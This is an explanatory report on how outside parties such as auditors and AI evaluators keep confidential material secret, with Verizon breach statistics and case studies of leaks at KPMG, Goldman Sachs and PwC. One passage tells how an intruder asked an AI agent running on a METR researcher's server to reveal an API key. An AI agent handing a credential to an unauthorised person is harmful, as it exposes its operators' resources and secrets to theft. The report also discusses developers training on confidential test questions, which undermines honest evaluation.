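# How reliably outside parties keep confidential data secret, and how breaches are detected

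## What does it mean to entrust a secret to an outside party?

Organisations often have to share confidential material with people who do not work for them. Companies show their accounts to auditors, hospitals send patient records to researchers, and tax authorities give returns to the contractors who process them. The recipients have a duty, by contract or by law, not to pass the material on. A person or organisation that holds someone else's confidential material under such a duty is called an outside holder. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now also use outside holders, letting independent organisations test their most capable systems before release.

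In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published one such test, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports that it worked under a "standard NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement) and that OpenAI gave it things ordinary customers never see: a "railfree" version of the model, the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), answers to a questionnaire about risk, and information about incidents inside the company. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that a railfree version has no outer filters and has not learned to refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio, which tests for biological misuse, also had a railfree version.

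METR held OpenAI's secrets, but it also exposed its own tasks to OpenAI when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR keeps many of its tasks unpublished. HCAST, a collection on which its work draws, contains 189 tasks in 78 families, of which METR has released 11 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026). The strictest label, "fully_private", means that only METR has seen and used the task, according to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. But METR reached the model through an API, which sends text to the developer's computers and returns the model's reply. Testing of this kind shows the questions to the model's owner in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*.

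A breach is any access, disclosure or use of confidential material that the duty of secrecy does not allow. A leak is a breach in which the content reaches someone not entitled to it. An analyst who is allowed to read a secret report and uses it to trade shares has committed a breach without leaking anything.

### Models, weights and auditors

A model is a trained neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware can use the model without its owner's knowledge, so developers guard the weights closely. Trask and colleagues know of no leading developer that has given an outside evaluator its unencrypted weights so that test questions could stay secret. Most testers get narrower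 access, and the secrets they hold depend heavily on how narrow it is.

An evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives to a model under fixed conditions, with a rule for scoring the results. When testers reuse the same evaluation to compare many models, they call it a benchmark.

An external auditor is an independent organisation that uses non-public information to test a developer's models or check its claims. Much current practice is less rigorous than the word "auditor" implies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for rigorous verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". METR warns readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol test as robust formal oversight. The distinction matters less for secrecy, since a light-touch tester can fail to keep a secret as easily as a thorough one.

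### Three kinds of confidential evaluation material

Test questions and their answers must stay hidden from the developer of the model being tested, and above all must stay out of the model's training data. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model trained on the questions to a student who has peeked at the exam paper, since a perfect score then means little. The questions must also stay off the public web, because developers collect training text there.

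The developer has to receive the questions to do its part of the test, so testers ask it for promises. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that sets abstract puzzles for AI systems, requires every company whose model it tests to agree to retain no data. It still calls the puzzles it sends out "Semi-Private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. Well-known scores depend on that promise, including the 62.7% and 99.9% that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports for the Semi-Private set under two different test set-ups.

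Unpublished results need protecting from competitors, investors, journalists and anyone else who could profit from early news. A result on an unreleased model reveals that the model exists and roughly how good it is. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know a non-public model's capabilities, testing schedule or developer, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both parties to a conversation know which model it is. This kind of secret usually expires. ARC Prize, for example, promises to publish its results on an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's public release.

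Developer secrets that the auditor has seen are the most sensitive of the three, at least in METR's ranking, which puts information about a model's architecture, training process and release date, and about internal incidents, above the outputs of private models. The auditor must keep these secrets from rival developers and from attackers who might steal them for a rival or a government. The rivals may be clients of the same auditor. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that the organisation had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single study in 2026. Such an auditor must keep each company's secrets from the other three, and therefore from some of its own staff.

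### How secrets get out

Attackers can break in. In March 2026, an intruder stole an API key, a password-like string that lets a program use a model, from a METR researcher's personal cloud server. METR (2026) blames an app whose login check failed silently, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The intruder asked an AI agent running on the server to reveal the key. The key gave access only to models that the public could already use, and METR believes the intruder reached nothing sensitive.

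Confidential data can also be exposed by accident. That spring METR put a transcript viewer online with a bug that would have let a visitor query unpublished evaluation data, and the database included some outputs from sensitive models that had been put there by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR. This was a breach, because the duty forbids putting material within reach of strangers, even if none of them read it. It was also a leak if anyone unentitled read the data, but METR found no indication that the attackers then probing its systems had done so. Most accidents are probably more mundane. METR's list of easy slips includes letting a sensitive calendar entry appear on a meeting-room display and telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a certain model, which lets the listener work out what it does have.

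An insider can also disclose on purpose, by passing material to a journalist, a rival or a friend. Security software is less likely to catch this, because the person logged in properly and was authorised to open the file. An organisation can check backgrounds before hiring and limit how many people know any one thing. METR does both, and allows only the researchers on a given evaluation to generate or read that model's output.

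Using a secret beyond its permitted purpose is the easiest kind of breach to overlook, since the material may never leave the holder. METR warns its staff about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. A developer that receives test questions in order to answer them and then trains on them also commits this kind of breach, even if it does so unintentionally. Trask and colleagues argue that even contracts and no-log systems could fail to stop test data from slipping into later training.

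*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses a different classification, listing seven security risks of outside access, including accidental exposure, compromised credentials and theft of the model itself. The list is based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so it reflects specialists' concerns and doesn't show how often each risk occurs. It also includes tampering with a model, which can do great harm without revealing any secret.

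### What the law punishes, and who can invoke it

A non-disclosure agreement is a private contract. If the holder breaks it, the party that supplied the secret can sue for its losses or ask a court to forbid further disclosure, but outsiders normally can't do either. The usual remedy is compensation rather than punishment, and the supplier has to prove both the breach and the resulting loss. Many NDAs require the holder to give prompt notice of an unauthorised disclosure, but this duty exists only if the contract includes it.

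AI testing is mostly done under contracts of this type, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees their terms. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol discloses some of them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report's text. METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material and that it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A contract that prevents leaks can therefore also suppress findings. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had even stricter terms. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

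Data-use agreements, common in medical and social research, are also contracts. They specify who may use a particular dataset and for what purpose, and they usually forbid users to identify the people in it. The data's owner enforces the agreement, often by cutting off access, which can hurt a researcher more than a lawsuit. Self-reporting is more firmly established in these agreements. Under the privacy rule of the American health-records law HIPAA, anyone who receives a "limited data set" of patient records must agree to report any use or disclosure they become aware of that the agreement doesn't allow.

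Lawyers, doctors and accountants owe secrecy to every client, whether or not a contract mentions it, and a licensing body can suspend or expel those who break it. Some countries also make a breach of professional secrecy a crime, which in France carries up to a year in prison. Duties to disclose a breach vary by profession and country. In a 2018 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association told lawyers to inform current clients of a data breach that involves important confidential information about them. AI auditors hold no comparable licence that could be revoked for a breach. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for them, with an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

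In a lawsuit, each side may have to give the other its confidential documents, and a judge can issue a protective order that limits who reads them, sometimes to the opposing lawyers alone. The injured side reports violations to the court, which can punish them with fines, an order to pay legal costs, or a finding of contempt. American protective orders commonly require a party that learns of an improper disclosure to tell the other side at once and try to retrieve the documents.

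Criminal statutes carry the heaviest penalties but cover the fewest people. An American official or contractor who wilfully discloses a tax return faces up to five years in prison. Under a separate statute, federal employees who disclose trade secrets they learn at work face up to a year in prison and dismissal. That statute would apply to staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models before release, but not to employees of METR, whom prosecutors could charge mainly under the general law against stealing trade secrets. Only public prosecutors can bring such charges, so the owner of the secret can do little more than complain to them. These statutes do not generally require offenders to report themselves, although agencies' internal rules often require staff to report incidents. General breach-notification laws fill only part of the gap because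 they mostly cover personal data.

### Copies, and what the statistics can count

These protections do nothing until somebody learns of the breach, and information is unusually easy to take unnoticed. Unlike stealing a painting, copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner can go on using it for years without suspecting anything.

The theft of METR's key came to light because the thief ran up usage, consuming credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. This usage was slow to stand out because METR's own tests use large volumes and produce strange errors, not all staff could see data on rate-limited requests (those refused because a key has been used too heavily) on its internal dashboard, and the developer had donated the credits, so no natural spending limit applied. Copying a list of test questions runs up no usage, so evidence of it has to come from a log of who opened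 the file, from the content turning up somewhere it should not be, or from a confession. Recovering one copy does not show whether others exist.

Any figure for how often outside holders fail depends on three quantities. The breach rate is the number of breaches divided by a stated number of chances for one, such as audits carried out or holders per year. The denominator matters because one holder may carry out dozens of audits in a year. The detection probability is the chance that someone who could act on a breach notices it. The reporting probability is the chance that a noticed breach becomes public and so enters the statistics.

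Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 audits lead to 40 breaches, that somebody notices half of them, and that one in five of those noticed becomes public. Public records would show four breaches, or 0.4% of audits, when the true rate is 4%. If every noticed breach became public, the recorded rate would rise to 2% even though nobody had become more careless. An organisation that publishes its own incidents, as METR did in August 2026, can therefore look worse in such figures than one that doesn't.

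## How often do outside parties appear in breach statistics?

Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Third parties were involved in 15% of the breaches in its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 30% in its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* and 48% in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary*.

| Edition | Period covered | Confirmed breaches | Share involving a third party |
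|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | November 2022 to October 2023 | 10,626 | 15% |
| 2025 | November 2023 to October 2024 | 12,195 | 30% |
| 2026 | November 2024 to October 2025 | more than 22,000 | 48% |

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses cases from almost a hundred contributors, including law enforcement agencies, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and Verizon's own investigators. The victims are in 145 countries.

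The 48% figure is of limited use to a company deciding whether to give its secrets to an auditor. Verizon defines "third party" very broadly, and a share of breaches doesn't measure how likely a breach is.

### What Verizon counts as a third party

Verizon's definition of a breach involving an outside party, set out in the 2024 edition, includes breaches in which attackers got in through a business partner. In 2013, for example, attackers reached the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. The definition also covers theft from a company that stored or processed the victim's data, and cases in which attackers hijack a software maker's development process to send malicious updates to its customers, as happened to SolarWinds. Physical break-ins at a partner's premises count too.

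Verizon also counts a breach as third-party involvement when attackers exploit a flaw in a supplier's software. It called this the "controversial part" of the measure and justified it by arguing that customers suffer when a software maker's quality control fails. It left out cases in which attackers exploited badly configured software, since the customer is often responsible for the configuration. So if a hospital is slow to patch its email server and attackers get in through the flaw, Verizon records third-party involvement, even though no outside party ever held the hospital's records.

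The definition seems to have stayed the same since then. In 2025, Verizon described the 30% as a new figure for the measure it had introduced the year before, and sorted the relationships into three kinds: vendors whose software the victim runs, vendors that host the victim's data, and vendors that connect to the victim's network. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists the same three kinds for the latest edition, which still includes flaws in a vendor's product.

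Of those vendors, only the one that hosts data clearly holds the victim's data. A vendor with a network connection may hold little more than passwords, and a software maker usually holds nothing belonging to the victim. An external auditor that keeps a developer's documents on its own machines resembles the hosting vendor, so the relevant share of breaches is less than 48%, perhaps much less.

By a rough estimate, flaws in suppliers' software could account for more than half of the 48% third-party figure in Verizon's 2026 report. Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of 19,905 breaches, a count that excludes errors and insider misuse. That is about 6,200 breaches. If all of them involved a flaw in a supplier's product, they would make up about 28 of the 48 percentage points. The true contribution is probably lower, because some of the flaws will have been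 in the victims' own code. In the 2024 edition, exploited vulnerabilities were the main driver of the third-party figure.

Verizon, by contrast, defines a breach narrowly, as the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. This is close to what this report means by a leak. METR's faulty transcript viewer would probably not meet Verizon's definition, since METR found no sign that attackers had read the data. Nor would a developer's training a model on test questions it had received legitimately, since the questions would never have reached anyone new.

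### Attacks on outside parties and failures by them

In most third-party cases, criminals attacked the third party or its product. Verizon separately records who caused each breach, and partners appear far less often in that record.

In the 2025 edition, Verizon counted 757 breaches in which someone misused legitimate access, and business partners were among the culprits in 10% of them. It counted another 1,449 that resulted from mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, and partners were responsible for 2% of these. Misuse or mistakes by partners therefore played a part in about 100 of the 12,195 breaches, or less than 1%, while third parties had some involvement in 30%. That count is approximate because the percentages are rounded and some records lack details. In most earlier years, partners were involved in hardly any of the misuse cases.

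Verizon's cases suggest that clients choosing safeguards should focus more on ordinary computer security than on a partner's character, contracts and penalties. Those would matter most if partners' own staff caused most third-party breaches. According to TechTarget, Verizon traced many of the third-party incidents in the 2026 edition to weak authentication or to accounts with more access than they needed.

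A dishonest partner's breach may be much harder to notice than an attack by a ransomware gang, which announces itself when it asks for money, so the statistics don't establish that partners are nearly always honest and careful. The causes recorded also depend on which organizations contribute data. Several bodies that collect legally required breach notices joined the contributors to Verizon's 2024 edition, and the share of breaches involving an error reached 28%. Verizon took this as confirmation that errors are more common than press reports and incident-response cases suggest. A year later, the share of breaches that it classed mainly as errors had fallen from 25% to 12%. Verizon thought the likely reason was another change of contributors, rather than people making fewer mistakes.

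That history should make readers wary of the latest figures for professional services, the sector that includes law firms, accountants and consultants. In the 2026 edition, outsiders were behind 97% of that sector's breaches and insiders behind 3%. In public administration, insiders were behind 44%, which Verizon attributes partly to the number of letters and emails that officials send to the wrong address. Consultants make the same mistake, but a consultancy that misdirects a client's report may have no legal duty to tell anyone except the client, in which case the error is unlikely to reach Verizon.

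### A share is not a rate

Suppose 10,000 firms have 50 suppliers each. In one year the firms suffer 400 breaches, no firm has more than one, and 48% of the breaches come through a supplier. That makes 192 supplier breaches, so 1.9% of the firms have one. But the firms have 500,000 supplier relationships, and 192 out of 500,000 is 0.04%. A firm deciding whether to hire one more supplier cares mainly about the 0.04%, which it couldn't calculate from the 48% alone.

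The third-party share can also rise when the risk from suppliers doesn't. If the same firms improve their own defences and the breaches that don't involve suppliers fall from 208 to 100, the third-party share rises from 48% to 66%, even though suppliers have caused the same number of breaches as before.

Comparing sectors by the share of their breaches that involved third parties can mislead readers about how risky each sector's suppliers are. In the 2026 edition, third parties were involved in 68% of retail breaches and 32% of healthcare breaches. Verizon had 806 breaches in retail and 1,438 in healthcare, so the numbers of third-party cases were closer, at about 550 and 460. To tell which sector's suppliers were riskier, one would also need to know how many retailers and healthcare providers Verizon's contributors could see, and how many suppliers each one used.

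Verizon doesn't claim to measure how often outside parties are involved in breaches overall. In its 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report, it described its data as "a sample of convenience", meaning that it uses the cases its contributors happen to have, not a random sample from all organisations. It also acknowledged that many breaches go unreported and that the victims of many others don't yet know about them.

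The counts are therefore weak evidence of trends. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, breaches rose from 1,147 to 2,558 in professional services and from 319 to 1,048 in wholesale trade, but fell slightly in healthcare, from 1,542 to 1,438. Attacks may well have increased, but it seems unlikely that the risk to wholesalers more than tripled while the risk to hospitals fell. New contributors with many small ransomware cases could produce the same pattern, and they would affect the healthcare count less because reporting there was already fuller.

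### Where a denominator might come from

American healthcare has some of the strictest breach reporting of any sector. Organisations must notify the federal health department of breaches of unsecured patient data, and the department publishes a list of breaches affecting 500 people or more. The list identifies "business associates", the legal term for outside firms that handle patient data for a hospital, doctor or insurer. These firms have legal duties to protect the data and report its loss.

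Even so, the list can't give a breach rate, because firms don't have to register as business associates and there is no official count of them to divide by. The firms also vary in how many clients they serve, since one may serve a single clinic and another thousands. The public list leaves out breaches that affect fewer than a set number of patients. That threshold has no equivalent for a set of secret test questions, where the theft of one file could expose every question.

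Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Healthcare Snapshot* (2025) describes notable breaches at radiology services, IT providers, medical transport firms and pharmacies. Several of these breaches spread to organisations that relied on those companies. Partners were the culprits in 4% of healthcare breaches, compared with 1% in professional services. Healthcare may have more trouble with partners, or may just report it better.

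Surveys can give a better estimate of the breach rate because they also count firms that had no breach, but the result depends heavily on the period the question covers. Suppose 25% of law firms say they have *ever* had a breach, and the typical firm is ten years old. If the risk was the same every year, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − 0.25)^(1/10), or about 2.8%. Reading the 25% as a yearly rate would overstate the risk by a factor of about nine.

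Asking about the past 12 months removes that difficulty but can introduce another. Cybersecurity surveys often ask about "breaches or attacks" together, so a firm that received a fraudulent email and deleted it can truthfully answer yes. The resulting percentage may be high but have little to do with lost secrets. A client wants to know whether, in the past year, any unauthorized person obtained confidential material that the firm was holding for someone else. Many surveys would count the theft of a laptop with an encrypted disk as a security incident, but the answer to the client's question would be no.

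The 2026 edition contains one figure about third parties with a proper denominator, although it measures weaknesses, not breaches. Among third-party organisations whose cloud accounts lacked properly secured multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password), Verizon found that only 23% had fully fixed the problem. Half of the individual faults were fixed within a month, but clearing half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions took almost eight months. Many outside parties evidently leave known weaknesses open for a long time, but calculating a breach rate from this would require knowing how often attackers find them.

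### One failure, many clients

The Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025 show why it matters what one counts. Companies connected Drift, a chat application, to Salesforce, the service where they keep customer records. To do this, each company gave Drift a token, a string of characters that lets one program use another without a password. Thieves obtained many companies' tokens and used them to take data from those companies' Salesforce accounts.

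*Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by the security blogger jcmunera (2026), names Google and the security company Zscaler among the victims of the Salesloft case. It explains that Verizon placed the case in two categories because Salesloft was a vendor connected to its clients' systems and Salesforce was a vendor hosting their data. A company could have chosen Salesforce carefully and still have lost its records through a chat tool that someone in its sales department had connected.

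Each client that lost data had its own breach and its own customers to inform, but the breaches had a common cause, so they are not separate evidence of how often suppliers fail. In the example of the 10,000 firms, suppose that all their suppliers come from a pool of 2,000 companies, and that the 192 supplier breaches resulted from failures at 12 of them. Then 0.6% of suppliers failed that year, while the same events affected 1.9% of firms and 0.04% of relationships.

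Shared suppliers also make a good record less reassuring. If 1,000 clients all use one supplier, and it has a 1% chance each year of a failure that exposes every one of them, then on average ten clients a year suffer a breach. The average would be the same if each client had a separate supplier with the same 1% risk and the failures were independent. But the yearly total would then usually fall between about 4 and 16, and a few years of records would be enough to estimate the risk quite well. With the shared supplier, all 1,000 clients suffer a breach in one year out of 100, on average, and none do in the other 99. Someone who watched that supplier for ten years would have about a 90% chance of seeing no breaches.

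Failures that affect many organizations at once can also shift Verizon's percentages from one year to the next. In the 2024 edition, breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability nearly tripled, and Verizon linked the rise to a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and to similar flaws. The same edition gives a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points for figures based on all its breaches. That margin reflects sample size and doesn't account for how much the figures can depend on whether one gang finds one flaw.

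AI auditing is concentrated in this way. During METR's study of four developers' internal models, an intruder who got far enough into METR's systems could have caused four breaches at once. An annual breach rate per audit would be a poor measure of that risk because the four breaches would not have been independent.

### What yearly rate do the figures support?

Verizon's data is not enough to estimate a professional firm's yearly breach rate, even as a useful range. The 2026 edition includes 2,558 confirmed breaches in professional services. If the contributors could see a million such firms, and each breach hit a different firm, the recorded rate would be 0.26% a year; with ten million firms, it would be 0.03%. Both firm counts are invented, and either rate would leave out any breaches the contributors missed.

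In the 2025 edition, Verizon knew the victim's size in 622 of the professional-services breaches, and 547 of those victims (88%) had no more than 1,000 staff. The great majority of firms are small, so this figure doesn't show that a small auditor is more likely to have a breach than a large one. The counts also don't separate law firms that lost their own payroll data from those that lost a client's secrets, and only the second kind of loss belongs in a breach rate for outside parties.

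## How well have people bound by secrecy law kept secrets?

Court papers and regulators' orders on individual breaches give details that Verizon's counts lack, including who took the material, why, and how the breach was discovered. The closest parallels to AI testing are cases in which an inspector's secrets reached the organisation being inspected. An accounting firm that knows which of its files an inspector will open has much the same advantage as an AI developer that has seen the test questions.

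### Audit inspectors and KPMG

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects public company audits by KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each year the board chooses some of the firm's audits, examines the files and records any deficiencies. It keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm, so that nobody can improve a weak file beforehand. KPMG admitted in a 2019 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, *In the Matter of KPMG LLP*, that it had obtained confidential lists of planned inspections three years running.

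KPMG was under pressure because the PCAOB had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined in its 2013 inspections, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. In April 2015, shortly before he left the PCAOB, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing the audits, and took the files with him on a personal hard drive. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, asked him over lunch on his first day at KPMG whether the PCAOB would inspect a certain bank's audit, and told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Sweet soon sent the complete list to his superior, Thomas Whittle.

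The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked its files on all but two of the audits. Sweet could still tell audit teams why the board had picked their audits, which helped them prepare for the inspectors' questions. He also gave the selection criteria to a consultant whom KPMG was paying to predict the following year's choices. That leak may have been more valuable, because the criteria might still apply after a year, when the list would be out of date.

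The next list came in March 2016, when Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry at missing a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG, and read her the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on all of them, but it was still within the 45 days auditors had after a report to assemble the final file. Sweet, Holder and others went through the files of seven banks and suggested to the audit teams what to change. Another partner, David Britt, told the teams on 35 bank audits that the extra work was routine, to hide its purpose.

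The PCAOB had often criticised how KPMG audited loan-loss allowances, the sums that banks set aside for loans that may go bad. In the 2016 inspections it had no comments on KPMG's work on general allowances, and it singled out two of the bank audits that Sweet had reviewed as so good that it wanted to learn why. After the scheme came to light, the board inspected ten other banks' audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the loan-loss work in six. The sample was small and the banks were different, so 60% is not a reliable estimate of what honest inspections of the first group would have found. Even so, the contrast is an unusually direct measure of how much advance knowledge of inspections can improve their results. Whittle worried that without a list for the next year the deficiencies would return and be hard to explain.

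Wada supplied a preliminary list in January 2017 and a list of 47 companies in February, which Middendorf called "too good not to use". These audits were still under way, so KPMG had much more scope to improve them. Whittle told Sweet to warn some of the partners in charge. One of them suspected from the warning that KPMG had confidential information. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB almost two years after Sweet copied the first files.

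KPMG paid $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB fined the firm's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved, at the time its largest fine on an individual in a settled case (PCAOB, 2022). Prosecutors secured six convictions, none of which still stands. A judge sentenced Wada to nine months in prison, according to Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al*, and Holder served eight months.

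### Bank examiners' papers at Goldman Sachs

American bank supervisors produce ratings, examination reports and internal guidance that are legally classed as confidential supervisory information. Nobody may use or disclose it without the regulator's approval. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, advised smaller banks on how to satisfy their supervisors, and knew the rule applied to its advisers.

In July 2014 Goldman hired Rohit Bansal, who had spent about eight years at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and had been its main contact for one of Goldman's clients. Three days after he started, a former colleague at the Reserve Bank sent him a confidential framework that supervisors were developing to judge how well banks manage risk. Bansal and his superior, Joseph Jiampietro, used it in at least five pitches that August and September to sell advice to client banks that supervisors would assess,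 according to the charges against Jiampietro in the Federal Reserve Board's *In the Matter of The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc*.

The charges also describe leaks of one bank's information to another. Jiampietro allegedly told colleagues to use a supervisors' survey of one bank "as a guide" for a presentation to a second bank, and the presentation allegedly contained passages copied or paraphrased from the survey. An AI auditor that tests several developers could cause the same kind of harm without sharing any documents, if what it learned at one company shaped its advice to another.

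The Board alleges that on the evening of 23 September 2014 Bansal gave Jiampietro the client bank's expected supervisory rating before examiners had told the bank. Three days later, Bansal emailed confidential material to a Goldman partner and others during a conference call. The partner recognised what it was and told the compliance department. Goldman dismissed Bansal and Jiampietro within a week and reported the matter to the authorities. The Daily Herald reported that Bansal had obtained about 35 documents in total from Jason Gross, his contact at the Reserve Bank.

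Bansal was involved for about two months, but the Board alleged that Jiampietro had been obtaining supervisory information since 2012. Jiampietro's performance review for 2013 had already noted colleagues' concerns about how he handled confidential client information. The same review placed him in the bottom 10% of managing directors, and his managers told him to bring in more revenue. Goldman had a written policy against using a previous employer's materials but did not monitor email for supervisory documents.

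Goldman paid New York's financial regulator $50 million and accepted a three-year ban on some advisory work, as American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case* reports. The Federal Reserve Board fined it another $36.3 million in 2016. Bansal and Gross each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Bansal received two years' probation, a $5,000 fine and 300 hours of community service, and Gross received a year's probation, according to Wealth Professional's *Two years' probation after man's reputation was "trashed on the internet"*. Federal Reserve Board (2015) announced Bansal's permanent ban from banking. Jiampietro agreed to a similar ban almost eight years after Goldman dismissed him, according to Federal Reserve Board (2022).

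### Tax plans at PwC Australia

Peter Collins, a tax partner at the accounting firm PwC, advised the Australian Treasury on laws to stop multinational companies avoiding tax. He signed a confidentiality agreement in December 2013 and attended private briefings while officials drafted the rules. Between 2013 and 2016 he shared what he learned with colleagues in Australia and overseas, some of whom passed it to clients. The inspected organisations in this case were the companies subject to the new law, and they could plan around it before it took effect in January 2016.

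According to the Australian Senate's *PwC*, the firm earned at least A$2.5 million from the first round of this work, while A$180 million a year in tax was at risk. The harm to a secret's owner can therefore be many times the gain to the person who breaks the duty, so a penalty that only takes away the profit would leave most of the damage uncompensated.

By April 2016 the tax office had noticed the effects, with companies trying to get around the new law. Later that year it demanded documents from the large accounting firms. PwC resisted with thousands of claims of legal professional privilege, the rule that lets clients keep legal advice private. At the end of 2017 the tax office found hints in the documents that Collins had broken his agreement. The public learned of the breach in January 2023, when Neil Chenoweth reported it in the Australian Financial Review (Australian Parliament, *The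 PwC breach of confidentiality obligations*).

Much of the five-year gap came from the authorities' caution and from secrecy law. The tax office passed selected documents to the police in March 2018, and about a year later the two agencies concluded that the evidence was too thin for a formal investigation. The tax office referred Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board, which licenses tax advisers, in July 2020, and the board took until January 2021 to open its investigation. Meanwhile, the tax office's secrecy rules allowed it to give the Treasury only a general warning, without details. In February 2018, after the first hints had emerged, Collins signed another confidentiality agreement with the Treasury, which still treated him as a trusted adviser.

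The board cancelled Collins's registration as a tax agent and barred him from reapplying for two years. It required PwC to train its staff on conflicts of interest and to report on its progress twice a year. In May 2023 a Senate committee published 144 pages of the firm's emails, which revealed the scale of the affair. The Treasury asked the police to investigate, the chief executive stood down and PwC suspended nine partners. PwC later told the Senate that 63 current or former staff had received at least one email containing the confidential information, though it argued that many could not have known from the email that anyone had broken a promise.

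The Australian Department of Finance's *Examination of PwC Australia's Ethical Soundness* (2025) points out that the breach did not arise from work the government had bought from PwC. Officials consulted Collins because they wanted expert advice, and the people with the most useful expertise also had clients who would pay to know the government's plans.

### KPMG Australia and its audit clients

KPMG's Australian firm, which is legally separate from the American one, has since faced a similar allegation. A whistleblower claims that KPMG used confidential documents from two audit clients, the property company Lendlease and the telecoms company Optus, to win work from three other companies. Senator Deborah O'Neill raised the claims in parliament in March 2026, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *KPMG:s globala chefsjurist lämnar*.

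The whistleblower first complained in 2024. KPMG has admitted that it mishandled the complaint, and its Australian chief executive and top auditor have left, according to The Straits Times' *KPMG scandal deepens Big Four accounting firms' woes in Australia*. The admission does not establish that the alleged misuse took place. Realtid, citing the Financial Times, reports that the whistleblower also approached KPMG's global leadership, which declined to open a formal inquiry. The global leadership said that it had no power to make the Australian firm act and that the evidence was too thin for its own inquiry.

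| Case | Duty, and who had access | What got out | Time hidden | Who noticed | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, United States | PCAOB inspectors, bound to keep inspection plans confidential | Lists of audits due for inspection and the criteria for choosing them | Almost two years | A KPMG partner outside the scheme | $50 million fine on the firm; prison terms, on convictions that no longer stand |
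| Goldman Sachs | Reserve Bank staff, under a legal ban on unapproved use or disclosure | About 35 documents, including bank examination material | About two months; over two years on the charges against Jiampietro | A Goldman partner who received an email | Fines of $50 million and $36.3 million on the firm; probation and bans from banking |
| PwC Australia | A tax adviser, under signed agreements with the Treasury | Plans for laws against tax avoidance | Up to four years before officials found hints; five more before the public knew | The tax office, in documents it had demanded for another reason | Two-year bar on registering as a tax agent; training and reporting duties for the firm |
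| KPMG Australia (alleged) | Auditors, with a professional duty to their clients | Clients' documents, for use in bids | Unknown before the 2024 complaint; about two more years before the public knew | A whistleblower | Pause on new federal work until 30 September 2026; loss of clients |

### Who took the secrets, and who noticed

In both American cases, an employee who changed jobs took secrets along, and a friend who had stayed behind then supplied more. Sweet brought the first files to KPMG, recommended Holder for a job there, and received information from her while she still worked at the PCAOB. When she left, Wada became the source. Goldman likewise got its papers from Bansal's former colleague. A ban on taking files home would have covered Sweet's hard drive, but it wouldn't have stopped Wada from reading names over the phone.

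Tighter access might have prevented the leak. Wada was inspecting a different accounting firm when he read out KPMG's list, so he apparently had no need to see it. METR's rule that only the researchers on an evaluation may handle that model's output is meant to prevent this kind of unnecessary access.

KPMG also made a leaked list less useful by locking its audit files sooner. It now locks them within two business days of a report, where it used to allow 45 days. The 2015 list had been little help in improving the files because most of them were already locked. AI testers could do something similar by requiring the developer to freeze the exact version of the model before any questions arrive. The developer couldn't then use the questions to improve that version, although it could still train its next model on them.

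Nobody appears to have sold a secret for cash in the two American cases. Bansal said he wanted to impress his bosses. Holder was hoping for a job at KPMG, and Wada had a grievance. The senior people at KPMG wanted to avoid more criticism from regulators. These motives are common at work, and a pre-hire background check would probably not have picked them up. An auditor's employee who hopes to work for an AI developer has a reason similar to Holder's to help it.

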